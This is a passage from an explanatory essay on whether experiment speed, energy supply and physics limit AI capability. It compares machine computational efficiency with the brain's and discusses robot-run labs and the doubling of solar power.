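Models can also run experiments. A mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 chemistry experiments unattended in eight days and used the results of each batch to choose the next. It found a mixture six times as active as its starting point at driving a chemical reaction with light. This example comes from chaotropy's own essay, which argues only against AI without instruments. The disagreement is therefore about how long the experiments would take.

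Suppose a project needs 200 tests, each of which takes a day and depends on the result of the one before. Even if the thinking between tests took no time, the project would take 200 days. If better reasoning could find the same answer in 50 well-chosen tests, it would take 50 days. Running tests in parallel would also save time, but only for tests that don't depend on one another. Neither method shortens an individual test, such as a clinical trial.

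A commenter on the essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that if new knowledge has to come from the world, exponential improvement requires gathering information at an exponentially increasing rate. The essayist could think of no way to do that.

One possible way would be to use robots that build more robots and laboratories. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and estimated that the system could double in size within weeks. Epoch AI's writers could think of no other published estimate of this kind. Raising the energy supply 3,000-fold takes fewer than 12 doublings. But the calculation assumes the robots already exist, and building more power stations is easier than making more discoveries.

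### How far above human level the limits lie

The safest estimate assumes only that computers become as efficient as the brain, and doesn't use the Landauer limit. A one-gigawatt site could then run the equivalent of 50 million brains. The electricity the world uses today could run about 160 billion, or 20 for every person alive. Brains already achieve this efficiency, so it is possible, and the power stations exist. Energy and physics therefore almost certainly don't limit AI to the level of one person, or even to the amount of thinking that all of humanity does.

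Machines could also become more efficient than the brain. The cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ operations per joule is about 200 times better than the brain's efficiency, and Forethought's limit is about 600,000 times better, although both ratios depend on the uncertain count of the brain's operations. Another commenter on the essay, who also expects growth to level off but far above human ability, adds that neurons fire at most about 100 times a second and that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, limits that don't apply to computers.

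How much ability all this computation could produce is much less certain. AI could surpass humans by a wide margin in mathematics, by a smaller one in fields where progress depends on waiting for test results, and by almost nothing in long-range forecasts of chaotic systems. The physical evidence supports the modest claim that nothing sets the limit near human level. It also rules out endless growth, since even the Sun's output is finite. It doesn't show whether AI progress can sustain itself before it reaches physical limits, because that depends on how quickly people and machines can build and experiment.
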